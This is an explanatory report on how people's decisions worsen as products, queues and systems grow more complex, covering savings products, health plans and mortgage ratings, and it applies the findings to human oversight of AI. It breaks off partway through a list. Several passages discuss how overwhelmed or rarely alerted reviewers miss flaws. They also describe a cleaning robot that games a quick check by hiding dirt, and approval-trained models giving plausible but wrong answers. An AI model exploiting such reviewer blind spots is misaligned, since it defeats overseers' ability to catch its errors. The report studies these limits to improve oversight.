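# How Well People Decide as Their Surroundings Grow More Complex, and What It Means for Overseeing AI

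## What decision quality, complexity and oversight mean here

Human oversight means that a person or body, the overseer, judges, approves, corrects or stops what another party or a machine does. Supervisors oversee banks, operators oversee reactors, and reviewers oversee code that someone else wrote. People now oversee artificial intelligence (AI) too, and in some places the law requires it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when it poses a risk, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In their account, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so.

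Growing complexity can make it harder for people to understand what they are judging. People who choose savings products, rate mortgage securities or watch a control room make more mistakes, and different ones, as the thing they must judge gains parts or rules, grows in volume or speeds up. AI can add to all of these kinds of complexity, because a system that writes code or trades shares gives its overseer more to judge, often in a form the overseer did not design. To measure how far competence falls as complexity grows, researchers need some standard for calling a decision bad.

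### Benchmarks for a good decision

Decision quality is how close a decision comes to a stated benchmark. Without a benchmark, it is impossible to tell a bad choice from an unusual one. A saver who picks a cautious product with a low return may have misread the terms, or may simply dislike risk. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's aims and calculated perfectly would choose differently. The definition is clear enough, but nobody can observe those aims directly.

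Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways around this problem in experiments with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. The first checked whether people had misunderstood key facts. The choices it flagged as mistakes were reliably mistakes, but it missed a substantial share of the choices that were objectively improvable. The second, asking people how confident they felt, worked poorly because people often hold misconceptions with high confidence, and low confidence often meant only that a person was unsure whether a gamble would pay off or was nearly indifferent between the options. The third looked for the same odd pattern in a similar task where it would plainly be an error. Most of the resemblance between choices in the two tasks faded once subjects understood the tasks.

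Objective benchmarks avoid much of this trouble, and this report draws on four kinds. The first is whether people choose a dominated option, which is worse than another available option in every circumstance, so no taste or attitude to risk can justify choosing it. This test exposes only a narrow class of mistakes, since a buyer can avoid every dominated option and still choose badly. The second is a later outcome, such as the share of loans that default, which can be compared with an earlier forecast. Outcomes arrive late and reflect luck as well as judgement, so researchers need many of them. The third is a planted error, where an experimenter inserts a known flaw and counts how many reviewers find it, though planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The fourth is a known diagnosis, the true cause of a fault as established by a simulator script or an accident investigation.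 Researchers can compare it with what the operators believed at the time, but hindsight can make that comparison unfair, because a cause that is obvious to an investigator may have been one of many that seemed plausible to the operators.

*EduPanel* (2026) used the planted-error method to study how experts review an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers made some of the system's ratings wrong on purpose, and the experts caught 44% of these errors. This is the detection rate, the share of real errors that a reviewer finds. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that a reviewer objects to, because a reviewer who rejects everything detects every error. Here the false-alarm rate was 10%. The experts revised their own ratings about as rarely when the system was wrong (21% of the time) as when it was correct (17%), so noticing a fault did not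 reliably lead to a correction.

A single decision that meets its benchmark is weak evidence of competence because, as Bernheim and colleagues point out, a person can pick the right option for the wrong reason. Competence shows in how often a person's decisions meet their benchmarks over many decisions.

### What can grow more complex

"Complexity" covers several things that can increase separately. Wood, in *Task complexity*, distinguished a task's component complexity (how many distinct acts and pieces of information it involves), its coordinative complexity (how these depend on one another) and its dynamic complexity (how they change over time). A somewhat finer division is useful for overseers. For a software change awaiting review, for example, the parts are the files it touches, and the rules are the standards it must meet. Concepts are the ideas a reviewer has to know to understand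 the code, and interactions occur where an edit in one file alters what another file does. Volume is the number of changes in the queue, and speed is how soon each takes effect. Hidden states are conditions inside the running program that no log or display shows.

Gabaix and Graeber (2024), in *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, give the idea a mathematical form. They measure complexity either by the mental effort a person needs to reach a given quality of decision, or by the shortfall in quality at a given effort. In the simplest version of their model,

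Q = (L/C)^(1−α), up to a maximum of 1,

where L is effort, C is the complexity of the problem, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the returns to effort shrink. Q is the share of the possible gain, over not thinking at all, that the person achieves. With their illustrative values, C = 100 and α = 3/4, a perfect decision takes 100 units of effort, while 25 units already buy about 71% of the gain. This is why sensible people stop early.

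In the model, ten parts of equal importance and difficulty make a problem ten times as complex as one such part, but if a single part dominates the result, complexity (C) stays close to that of the part alone. Interactions between parts add to C. For example, someone who likes fish with lemon cannot decide how much fish to buy without deciding how much lemon to buy, and vice versa. In a small experiment on saving and spending, people spent longer on the problems that the model ranks as more complex, found them harder and made larger errors.

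### A harder task, less time, or less skill

Oversight can get worse because the task became harder, because the overseer has less time or attention for each item, or because the overseer has become less skilled. In the formula, doubling the complexity while effort stays at 25 units lowers quality from 71% to 59%. Halving the effort on the original problem has the same effect, because only the ratio of effort to complexity counts. A loss of skill could also lower quality by raising C for that person. Someone who sees only the worse decisions therefore cannot tell which cause is at work, but an experimenter can find out by changing one while holding the other two fixed.

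These problems have different remedies. A simpler product or a clearer display makes a hard task easier but doesn't help a reviewer with a thousand items in the queue. More staff would help that reviewer, but people who have never done the work by hand may lack the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge linked this danger to automation itself.

To isolate the pressure that volume puts on a reviewer, suppose the reviewer has 10 hours a week and the system producing the work becomes both more productive and more reliable.

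| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Items per week | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of items flawed | 2% | 1% |
| Flawed items | 2 | 10 |
| Time per item | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Detection rate | 70% | 20% |
| Flaws caught | 1.4 | 2 |
| Flaws that slip through | 0.6 | 8 |

Each item is now half as likely to contain a flaw, yet about thirteen times as many flaws get past the reviewer. The share of all items with an undetected flaw has also risen, from 0.6% to 0.8%. If the reviewer had kept a detection rate of 70%, 3 flaws would have slipped through, so greater volume accounts for part of the increase and hurried reading for the rest. To get back to 0.6 undetected flaws, the reviewer would have to catch 94% of the flaws at 36 seconds per item, or the flaw rate would have to fall to 0.075%, less than a twenty-fifth of its original level. Reading 100 items with the original care and approving the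 other 900 unread would let even more flaws through, 9.3 on average.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, makes a similar calculation in reply to the common objection that more accurate AI will reduce the overseer's work. If AI triples the applications that reach a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. The paper adds that people disproportionately miss rare errors, so verifying output can take more effort as the output improves.

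The fall from 70% to 20% is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Experiments support its direction, at least for the effect of rarity. When targets in a visual search become rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that changes in prevalence alone have raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more. Searchers miss more targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one, not because their eyesight gets worse. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect, and that attempts to reduce it have mostly had disappointing results.

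How much of this applies to a reader of code or reports is less certain. The studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled compare targets present in 1–30% of trials with targets present in 40–60%, so they give no direct estimate of the effect of a drop from 2% to 1%. In a road-hazard task, the effect appeared only when people learned whether their answers were right. A reviewer who never hears about missed flaws might therefore hold a steadier threshold, but would still have only 36 seconds.

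Whether adding reviewers helps depends on how an organisation combines their verdicts. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgements of images usually lowered the miss rate. But when only 10% of the images were true cases, individuals could miss more than half of them, and pooling raised the miss rate further. Suppose three reviewers each catch 20% of flaws independently. A majority vote would catch only about 10%, because at least two reviewers must spot the same flaw. Letting any one objection stop an item would catch about 49%, but would also produce more false alarms.

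### How AI researchers came to the question

AI researchers first encountered the problem as a shortage of human time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a robot that learns to clean an office. Its designers would like to reward it according to how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. They rely instead on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can pass by sweeping the mess under the rug. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight. It suggests using the limited time for oversight well, for instance by combining a few careful evaluations with many quick ones and learning when the quick ones can be trusted.

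By 2022 the emphasis had moved to the ability of the systems being supervised. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The paper tests a design called sandwiching, in which a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the researchers then check those answers against experts or an answer key. On specialised exam questions, people scored 57% alone and 75% with an unreliable chat assistant. On questions about a long story, with five minutes to answer, they scored 49% alone and 77% with the assistant. The model's own best scores were 66% on the exam questions and 67% on the story questions.

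The results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one from each group who had done far better unaided. Participants were also overconfident. On the exam questions, help from the model raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, but only 81% of the pooled answers given with the maximum confidence of 99% were right. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

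Lack of time is a concern again now that AI writes most new code at leading AI companies. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before experts can no longer understand it. They found no documented case of a leading developer using a scalable-oversight protocol in production, and they knew of no literature on scaling the human side of oversight to large volumes.

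The argument that the human side of oversight needs its own experiments dates from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). The paper starts from a proposed method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Debate could lead good judges to conclusions they would never have found alone, but weak judges would reward arguments that exploited their biases, and training would then make the systems better at exploiting them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only if judges are above some threshold of ability, and they admitted that nobody knew whether people are above it.

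AI systems of the time could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play every part. The experimenters should know the true answer but the judge should not, which is the benchmark requirement again. In one of their informal trials, a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the lying debater. The honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding, so in the next trial they let the judge ask questions throughout. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since taken up the programme. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda includes the question of how to keep human auditors attentive when nearly everything they see is fine.

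### What evidence from other fields can show

The case for applying lessons from banks and control rooms to AI oversight is that the overseers are human in each. As Irving and Askell write, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." People have limited attention and tend to miss rare events, whatever their job. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat decades of research on aviation and nuclear power as a starting point for overseeing AI.

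They also list what is new about AI systems: they are opaque and probabilistic, they can act on their own over many steps, their performance can drift after release, and they go from development to use more quickly. Another difference is that developers train AI systems partly on human approval. Irving and Askell warn that such training can produce answers that sound right but are wrong in ways people do not notice, without any intent to deceive. A reactor does not adapt to its operators' blind spots in this way. Finance may be the closer parallel in this respect, since a seller has at least a motive to learn what buyers overlook.

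Older evidence can therefore show that a mechanism exists, the direction of its effect, and sometimes whether a design change helped. Its numbers do not carry over, so a miss rate from baggage screening is not an estimate for someone who reviews an AI system's code. Irving and Askell expected comparisons to carry over better than absolute scores. In their view, a finding that one format beats another is more likely to hold for future systems than a finding that a format is 90% reliable. They also thought failures were easier to believe than successes, because they expected the overseer's problem to get harder as systems improve. However, a failure in an old case does not prove that the same failure is unavoidable now, because an overseer of AI can use AI to help with the checking, which the operators and bank supervisors of earlier decades could not.

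## Buyers of structured savings products and health insurance

A household choosing a savings product or a health plan must judge something another party designed, and researchers can measure many of these choices against firm benchmarks. The products have gained parts and rules, and the parts interact. Time pressure matters little, since European banks typically kept a structured product on sale for four to eight weeks.

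A structured product is an investment that pays out according to a preset formula, usually one based on share prices. Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, quote the formula of Jayanne 4, which the French bank Crédit Agricole sold in 2007 and which took in more than €2 billion. It ran for eight years and depended on a basket of four share indices, two of them from Britain and Japan. The payout worked as follows:

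1. Investors get their original money back at the end, whatever the indices do.
2. The product earns a credit of 5% in each of the first three years. In each of the next five years it earns another 5% if even the worst of the four indices stands at or above its starting level, and nothing otherwise. The credits therefore total between 15% and 40%.
3. Every six months the bank records how far the basket has moved since the start. At the end it averages these readings, up to a maximum of 100%.
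4. On top of the original money, investors receive either the total of the credits or the average from step 3, whichever is larger.

Suppose the basket rises steadily by 60% over the eight years. The average of the 16 readings is only about 32%, because the early readings, taken when the basket had barely risen, count as much as the last one. If all four indices stay above their starting levels, the credits total 40% and the investor receives 40%. If one index spends the last five years below its starting level, the credits stop at 15% and the investor receives the 32% average instead. Even the full 40% is only 4.3% a year, compounded. Jayanne 4 actually paid 116% of the original investment in 2015, one percentage point above the minimum of 115%. Célérier and Vallée put the return at 1.8% a year.

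A buyer who has worked through all this still does not know what the product is worth, because that depends on how likely each outcome is. If each of the four indexes has a 70% chance of being above its starting level in a given year, the chance of earning the credit is 70% when they move in lockstep but only 24% when they move independently. The buyer also has to estimate when the basket will rise, since an early rise lifts the average more than a late one. Célérier and Vallée priced a sample of structured products with professional software that simulates possible market paths. They chose products based on a single index, partly to avoid having to assume how the parts of a basket move together.

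### More features, higher margins

Célérier and Vallée's full data cover 53,541 products offered to households in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010. A program scanned a standard English description of each payout formula and counted its features, the separate provisions a buyer has to understand. For example, a German product from 2002 called Unigarant had one feature, which paid investors half of any rise in a European share index. A French product from 2010 called Fixeo had three. It ended early and paid 112% if the index was at or above its starting level after 18 months. Otherwise it ran for three years and paid 124% if the index finished at or above its starting level. If the index finished below 60% of that level, the investor bore the whole fall.

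The average product had 2.5 features, and the most complex had seven. Complexity rose by more than 15% over the period and declined almost not at all during the financial crisis. Counting features assumes that they are all equally hard to understand, as Célérier and Vallée acknowledge. Gabaix and Graeber's weighted measure might rank some of these products differently.

Banks advertised the headline rate, the yearly return in the best case, in brochures and sometimes in the product's name. It averaged 8.2%, at a time when the benchmark interest rate averaged 3.7%. The study also estimated the bank's hidden margin, the gap between the price of a product and what it cost the bank to provide the payout. An additional feature went with a higher headline rate, a higher margin and a lower eventual return:

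| | Change per additional feature (percentage points a year) | Products in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Headline rate | +0.29 | 26,352 |
| Bank's hidden margin | +0.34 | 141 |
| Realised return | −0.40 | 5,282 |

The paper's text gives the fall in realised return as 0.58 points, but its regression table gives 0.40. The products with known outcomes earned an average of 2% a year, 1.7 points less than a risk-free investment of the same length. Those products matured before 2011, so the period includes the 2008 crash. The margin is better evidence of what complexity cost buyers, because it does not depend on what markets did later, but that estimate comes from 141 products from two months in 2009 and 2010. All three figures are correlations.

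Célérier and Vallée doubt that the pattern arose because banks added features to match the risks that different households wanted to take. Many features, such as averaging over time, have no clear effect on risk. Savings banks, whose customers are mostly rural households and people on low to middle incomes, sold more complex products than commercial banks did, so this explanation would require those customers to have unusually complex preferences. The gap by which headline rates exceeded market interest rates also widened when market rates fell, as one would expect if banks were appealing to savers who missed the returns they used to get.

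### What investors expected

*Two plus two makes five?* (Hunt, Stewart and Zaliauskas, 2015) tested buyers' judgement more directly than studies of returns can, because low returns alone do not prove that buyers misjudged a product. The paper reports a survey for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that used five specially designed structured deposits. Each lasted five years, protected the original sum and paid a return based on the FTSE 100, the main index of British shares. The simplest paid half of any rise in the index. The most complex added up the index's ten half-yearly changes, counting each as at most 7% up or down, and paid the total if it was positive. The 384 investors surveyed judged up to three deposits each.

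Hunt and colleagues asked investors how they expected the FTSE 100 to perform and what return they expected from each deposit. They then calculated what each deposit would return if the investors' FTSE 100 forecasts were right. On average, investors expected the deposits to return 4.15% a year, but their own forecasts implied 2.29%, and the FCA's model gave 1.98%. For the simplest deposit to return 4.15% a year, the index would need to rise by about 45% in five years.

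Most of these investors understood the basic features of the deposits, and on average their forecasts for the index were close to the FCA's assumptions. They went wrong in working out what those forecasts meant for the deposits. These investors were better off and more financially sophisticated than the average British retail investor, so the wider public might do worse.

Structured Retail Products' *UK FCA misses chance to compare structured products to other investments* reported the industry's objection. Thomas Wulf of the European Structured Investment Products Association said investors might overestimate other products without a fixed return just as much. The criticism is fair, because investors overestimated even the simplest deposit. Without an ordinary fund for comparison, the survey cannot show how much of the error came from complexity.

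*Exploited by Complexity* does compare structured funds with simpler ones. It uses records of individual accounts to follow trading in structured funds, and finds that wealth moved from poorer, less sophisticated investors to richer, more sophisticated ones. Some transfer would occur in any market where richer people trade more skilfully, but it was substantially larger in structured funds than in simple ones. The study also covers a market crash that triggered a restructuring of some funds, after which their prices were expected to halve on a known day. The poorer and less sophisticated investors failed to respond effectively. Investors who did not understand the rule could hold on, or even buy, just before the fall, when those who understood it could sell in time.

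### Employees who chose dominated health plans

There is always some doubt about what the buyer of a savings product wanted. *Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) examined a choice with very little such doubt, in which 23,894 employees of a US firm picked health plans from a long menu. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they split medical bills between patient and insurer. The firm had priced them so that nearly every plan with a lower deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes) was a dominated option.

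Suppose two health plans are identical except that one has a $1,000 deductible, while the other has a $500 deductible and costs $600 more a year in premiums. The second plan is worse for an employee in any state of health. An employee with no medical bills loses $600 by choosing it, and one with large bills loses $100, because the lower deductible saves only $500.

Most of the employees chose dominated plans, and the excess cost equaled 24% of those plans' premiums. Lower-paid employees made the mistake more often. Most employees did not switch to a better-value plan the following year, so a year's experience did little to correct the mistake.

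Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor ran experiments and found that people chose these plans mainly because they did not understand health insurance. The size and complexity of the menu were not the main cause, and neither was an informed dislike of high deductibles. The choices in the experiments were hypothetical, but the results help to explain why the firm's employees made choices that cost them money.

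This firm is not unusual. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that the high-deductible plan financially dominates the low-deductible one at roughly half of the firms they studied, and that choosing it would typically save an employee more than $500 a year. They suggest that employers may create the problem by passing on large differences in average cost between the plans. A bad option can therefore arise without anyone intending to exploit the buyer, whereas the margin on a structured product goes to the bank that designed it.

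### Why people respond too weakly

A buyer who does not understand a product may still notice that a margin or premium has gone up, but react too little. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in 31 online experiments with 8,200 participants. Each experiment varied one fact that should affect a decision, such as the wage for a task, the interest rate on savings or the distance someone would drive a car. After each decision, participants stated the chance that it had not been their best one, a measure called cognitive uncertainty.

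In 93% of the experiments, people responded less to the fact being varied when they were more uncertain. Their response weakened by a third on average as their stated uncertainty rose from 0% to 50%. In the eight experiments with a known best answer, people responded less than they should have.

The paper's model treats a decision as a compromise between the best choice and a default, the choice a person would make before seeing the particulars:

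average decision = λ × best decision + (1 − λ) × default

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the person's reasoning about the problem becomes noisier. Suppose a saver would put €5,000 into a product before looking at its terms. If the right amount is €8,000 when the margin is low and €2,000 when it is high, and λ is 0.5, the saver invests €6,500 in the first case and €3,500 in the second. The higher margin should have cut the investment by €6,000 but cuts it by only €3,000. If many buyers behave this way, a seller loses less business by raising its margin when the product is hard to understand. This would help explain why banks earned more on complex products, though the experiments did not study banks.

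People responded more strongly, and felt surer of themselves, near what Enke and colleagues call simple points, where part of the problem disappears. For example, it is easy to decide how much to work for a wage of zero. At many of these points, one action is best whatever happens. Dominated health plans can still be popular, because a dominated option makes a choice easy only if people can see that it is dominated. To see that, the employees had to compare a year's extra premiums with the difference in deductibles.

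Each of these experiments varied a single fact, whereas a structured product has many. The results also do little to explain why people respond too strongly to some things, such as a prominent headline rate. Célérier and Vallée explain the pull of headline rates by salience, a different theory in which buyers give too much weight to the figure that stands out. In the same purchase, a saver could overreact to the rate on the brochure and underreact to the conditions attached to it. Paying participants ten times as much for good decisions made no meaningful difference in Enke and colleagues' experiments, so carelessness over small sums is unlikely to explain the weak responses.

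### When complexity helps the buyer

Complex products can also be good. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan et al., 2023) presents a theoretical model in which complexity makes a product's quality harder for a buyer to check. In the model, products become more complex and better when the interests of designer and buyer move closer together, but more complex and worse when demand rises or designers face less competition. One therefore cannot tell whether a product is bad by counting its features unless one also knows what its designer stood to gain.

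Sweden offers a favourable example. *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk‐Taking?* (Célérier, Sodini and Vallée, 2023) studied products with a capital guarantee, which return all or most of the original investment even if markets fall. Swedish banks introduced them between 2002 and 2007, and households took them up quickly. As they did, the expected returns on their portfolios rose, especially among people who had previously been wary of risk. A guarantee can lead such people to take some part in the share market. But the gain is in expected returns, and it depends on what the household would otherwise have held. The FCA's five deposits also protected the original sum, yet none was likely to beat an ordinary fixed-term cash deposit.

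Experience may matter more than wealth or education when people buy structured products. *Product Complexity, Investor Experience, and Returns* (De Genaro, Liberti and colleagues, 2024) used regulatory records of 43,223 structured products that about 151,000 investors in Brazil bought between 2016 and 2019. On average, complex products returned about 3.5 percentage points less than simpler ones after adjusting for risk, issuer and timing. But investors who had already traded shares or derivatives did better than newcomers, particularly on complex products. They were also younger, less wealthy and less likely to have a degree. In a basic comparison, newcomers earned 2.6 points a year less on complex products than on simpler ones. This difference was 5.86 points more favourable for experienced investors, which implies that they earned about 3 points a year more on complex products than on simpler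 ones, though part of their advantage came from where they chose to buy.

### Which remedies work

At the end of their survey, Hunt and colleagues tested whether better information would correct investors' valuations. Some investors saw what each deposit would pay in three scenarios for the index, and half of this group also saw the bank's hidden charge. Others saw the likely return according to the FCA's model. The scenarios had little effect. The model's figure lowered valuations by 0.41 percentage points more than the scenarios did, a modest correction for people who had overestimated returns by 1.87 points a year. The investors may have been tired by then, so the test could understate the effect of disclosure. The model's figure may have worked better because scenarios leave buyers with the hard task of judging how likely each one is. But buyers who rely on the figure must trust whoever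 built the model.

The EU's 2007 directive on investment markets, MiFID, required distributors to disclose their commercial and management fees. Célérier and Vallée suggest that this may have encouraged banks to move their profit into the payout formula. They found that more complex products had higher hidden margins but not higher disclosed fees.

The follow-up experiments suggest that shortening the menu of health insurance plans would not be enough by itself. An employer can do better by removing the dominated plans, which requires no knowledge of anyone's health or attitude to risk. Defaults could also protect people who never come to understand the choice. But a badly chosen default would probably persist, since most employees at the firm in *Choose to Lose* did not switch to a better plan the following year. Savings products have no equally obvious default, because savers differ in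 how long they can tie up their money and how much they can afford to lose.

Independent brokers can do some of the judging for the buyer, much as rating agencies were supposed to for professional buyers of mortgage securities. In Brazil, De Genaro and colleagues found higher returns on products sold through independent brokers than on those banks sold directly. More complex products had lower returns mainly when banks sold them directly, especially banks with thinner capital or more customer complaints. De Genaro and colleagues conclude that brokers screen out poor products. Yet only experienced investors earned a premium on complex products from brokers, and newcomers were less likely to use a broker, so newcomers benefited least from the screening even though they needed it most.

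Suitability checks require a seller to assess whether a product fits the customer, so they do not depend on the customer seeking help. Hunt and colleagues cite a survey of investors in Hong Kong by Chang, Tang and Zhang (2014), which found that people put less money into structured products when a check took place, especially if they were less financially capable. The survey shows that the checks changed behaviour in the intended direction, but not that the remaining purchases were good ones. The checks also need to cover the right products. MiFID required them for complex products, but most European structured products took the legal form of regulated investment funds, which the directive classed as "non-complex".

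Some regulators limited the products themselves, which protects buyers whether or not they understand what they are offered. Norway banned sales of structured products to retail investors in 2008. A ban reliably stops bad products, but it also rules out the kind of guarantee that seems to have helped cautious households in Sweden. In 2011 Belgium's regulator asked firms to voluntarily stop selling particularly complex products to individuals. In 2010 France had limited each formula to three features, but only for products that put the investor's capital at risk. That limit would not have applied to Jayanne 4, which guaranteed the original investment. Fixeo did put capital at risk, but it had three features by Célérier and Vallée's count, so it would have met the limit.

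## Rating agencies and mortgage securities before 2008

Most buyers of mortgage securities were large institutions with expert help that households lacked. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, employed specialists to rate how likely each security was to default, with AAA as the top grade. The sellers paid for these ratings. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of securities based on home loans, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the official US investigation.

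Mortgage deals grew more complex over the same period. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016), in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, studied US deals that mostly contained subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) or loans with little documentation. The average deal offered investors 11 separate securities in 1999 and 19 in 2006. The document describing a deal averaged 147 pages, and the longest were nearly 400. Volume also grew, and in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage securities, or about 36 every working day. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010) attributes the 9,029 figure to the commission's chairman.

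### Pooling and tranching

To turn risky loans into safe securities, a bank pools them and sells ranked claims on the pool, called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche until it is worthless, then on the next one up. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates the effect with two bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. The bank pools them and sells two $1 tranches. The junior tranche pays only if both bonds pay, and the senior tranche pays unless both fail. If the bonds fail independently, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of default (10% of 10%) and the junior tranche has a 19% chance. The pool is as risky as before, but the senior tranche is much safer than either bond.

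Tranches below the top were harder to sell, so banks pooled them and divided the new pools into tranches. Two junior tranches from separate pools, each with a 19% chance of default, can back a new senior claim that defaults only if both do, a 3.6% chance. A pool of debts divided into tranches is a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and one built from the tranches of other CDOs is a CDO-squared. Coval and colleagues also treat a CDO that holds tranches of mortgage securities as a CDO-squared, because it too has two layers.

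These gains depend on the bonds defaulting independently. If the two bonds always default together, the senior tranche has a 10% chance of defaulting, the same as each bond, rather than 1%. When agencies rated ordinary corporate bonds, they could judge each company separately. To rate a tranche, they had to estimate how likely all the loans in a pool were to default at once.

### How a small error grows

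If the two bonds each have a 12% chance of default, not 10%, each is 1.2 times as risky as the agency thought. Each layer squares this ratio, so the senior tranche, at 1.44%, is 1.44 times as risky as estimated, and a senior claim on two such tranches is about 2.07 times as risky.

Coval and colleagues simulated a more realistic case with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years and would repay half its value if it defaulted. The correlation between defaults, which measures how much bonds tend to default together, was 0.20 within a pool and zero between pools. In each pool, the junior tranche took the first 6% of losses, a middle tranche took the next 6%, and the senior tranche, 88% of the pool, took any further losses. The 40 middle tranches then formed the pool for a CDO-squared, which was divided in the same way. The table gives the ratings, without plus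 and minus signs, that result when one assumption is wrong.

| Tranche | Original assumptions | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 10% | Correlation 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, first layer | BBB | B | CCC | BB |
| Senior, first layer | AAA | AAA | A | A |
| Middle, second layer | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | B |
| Senior, second layer | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

If the default chance is 7.5%, the bonds stay within the BB band and most of the first layer keeps its AAA rating, but the second layer's middle tranche falls from AAA to BBB, the lowest investment-grade band. At 10%, that tranche loses half its expected payoff, while the first-layer middle tranches it was built from lose only 8% of theirs. Even the second layer's senior tranche falls to B at 12.5%, though it keeps its AAA rating at 10%.

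The second layer is so sensitive because it consists entirely of thin slices that lose money only once a pool's losses pass 6%, and a higher default rate brings all 40 pools closer to that threshold at once. The numbers are not those of any particular market, but the agencies' rating software used models of the same kind.

Real mortgage CDOs were more exposed than those in the simulation in one respect, because their pools did not fail independently. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission explains in *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of its final report, that bankers and agencies expected good loans in one region to offset bad ones in another. But when house prices fell, borrowers across the country defaulted in large numbers.

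### What happened to the top-rated securities

By August 2013, 37% of the AAA securities in Ghent and colleagues' sample had defaulted, as had 80% of those rated AA and 95% of those rated A or BBB. "Default" here includes any loss of principal and any fall to a rating of roughly CCC or below, so the 37% is not the share of their money that AAA investors lost. Still, AAA investors had accepted an average return of only 0.26 percentage points a year above a standard interbank interest rate, which suits an almost riskless security.

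CDOs deteriorated sooner. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 14% of the tranches it had rated AAA in CDOs of mortgages and other consumer debts, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Coval and colleagues also cite a count of 30 such tranches that Merrill Lynch sold in 2007, of which the agencies cut 27 from AAA to "junk", meaning below investment grade.

### Whether complex deals did worse

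Complexity might be harmless or even useful in such deals, since poor loans need more elaborate protection before they can support a safe security. If so, complex deals would contain worse loans, but their securities would default no more often than equally rated securities from simple deals. Ghent and colleagues tested this with an index of five measures: the number of loan groups, the number of securities, the length of the deal document, and the lengths of its sections on the loans and on how payments are divided.

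AAA securities that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had a default rate 6.2 percentage points higher. In the version published in 2019, the relative increase is 18%. Among lower-rated securities, the difference was only 0.7 points and not statistically significant, perhaps because nearly all of them defaulted.

Worse loans explain little of this pattern. When Ghent and colleagues adjusted for the share of loans that ended in foreclosure, the figure for AAA securities fell only from 6.2 to 6.1 points. They suggest that complicated payment rules let cash reach junior tranches early, while the loans were still performing, which left less protection for senior investors. Issuers usually owned the lowest tranche and gained from such payments. The pattern also held among deals by the same underwriter, so careless banks building complex deals does not fully explain it.

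Buyers did not demand a higher return on more complex securities. They accepted about 0.01 percentage points a year less, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Among securities with the same rating, those that paid more at the outset defaulted more often, so professional buyers were picking up some risks that the ratings missed, but not the risk from complexity.

Securities based on commercial property loans showed a similar pattern. In *Complexity and Loan Performance*, Furfine (2014) examined about 40,000 loans in 334 deals and found that loans in more complex deals performed worse, but neither the securities' prices nor the share of risk that sellers kept reflected this. Furfine's 2011 presentation of the work lists controls for the loans' visible features, later property prices and the institutions involved. Ghent and colleagues object that worse loans in complex deals prove little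 by themselves, because the structure is meant to protect investors from poor loans. Their own evidence is stronger on this point because it follows the securities that investors held. However, both studies are observational, and sellers chose how complex to make each deal.

### Bad assets that buyers cannot find

So far the buyer's problem has been a wrong estimate. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, show that a buyer with correct estimates can still be cheated. The argument runs roughly as follows:

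1. A seller has many assets and knows which ones are bad. Buyers know how many bad assets to expect but not which ones they are.
2. The seller builds many derivatives (here, securities whose payments depend on a bundle of assets), and each asset goes into several of them. An honest seller assigns assets at random, so every derivative gets roughly its fair share of bad ones.
3. A dishonest seller picks a few derivatives and puts a disproportionate number of bad assets into them. Those few are likely to fail, but each looks ordinary by itself.
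4. The rigged derivatives do share unusually many of the same assets. To find them, a buyer must search for a small group of derivatives and assets with more links between them than chance would produce.

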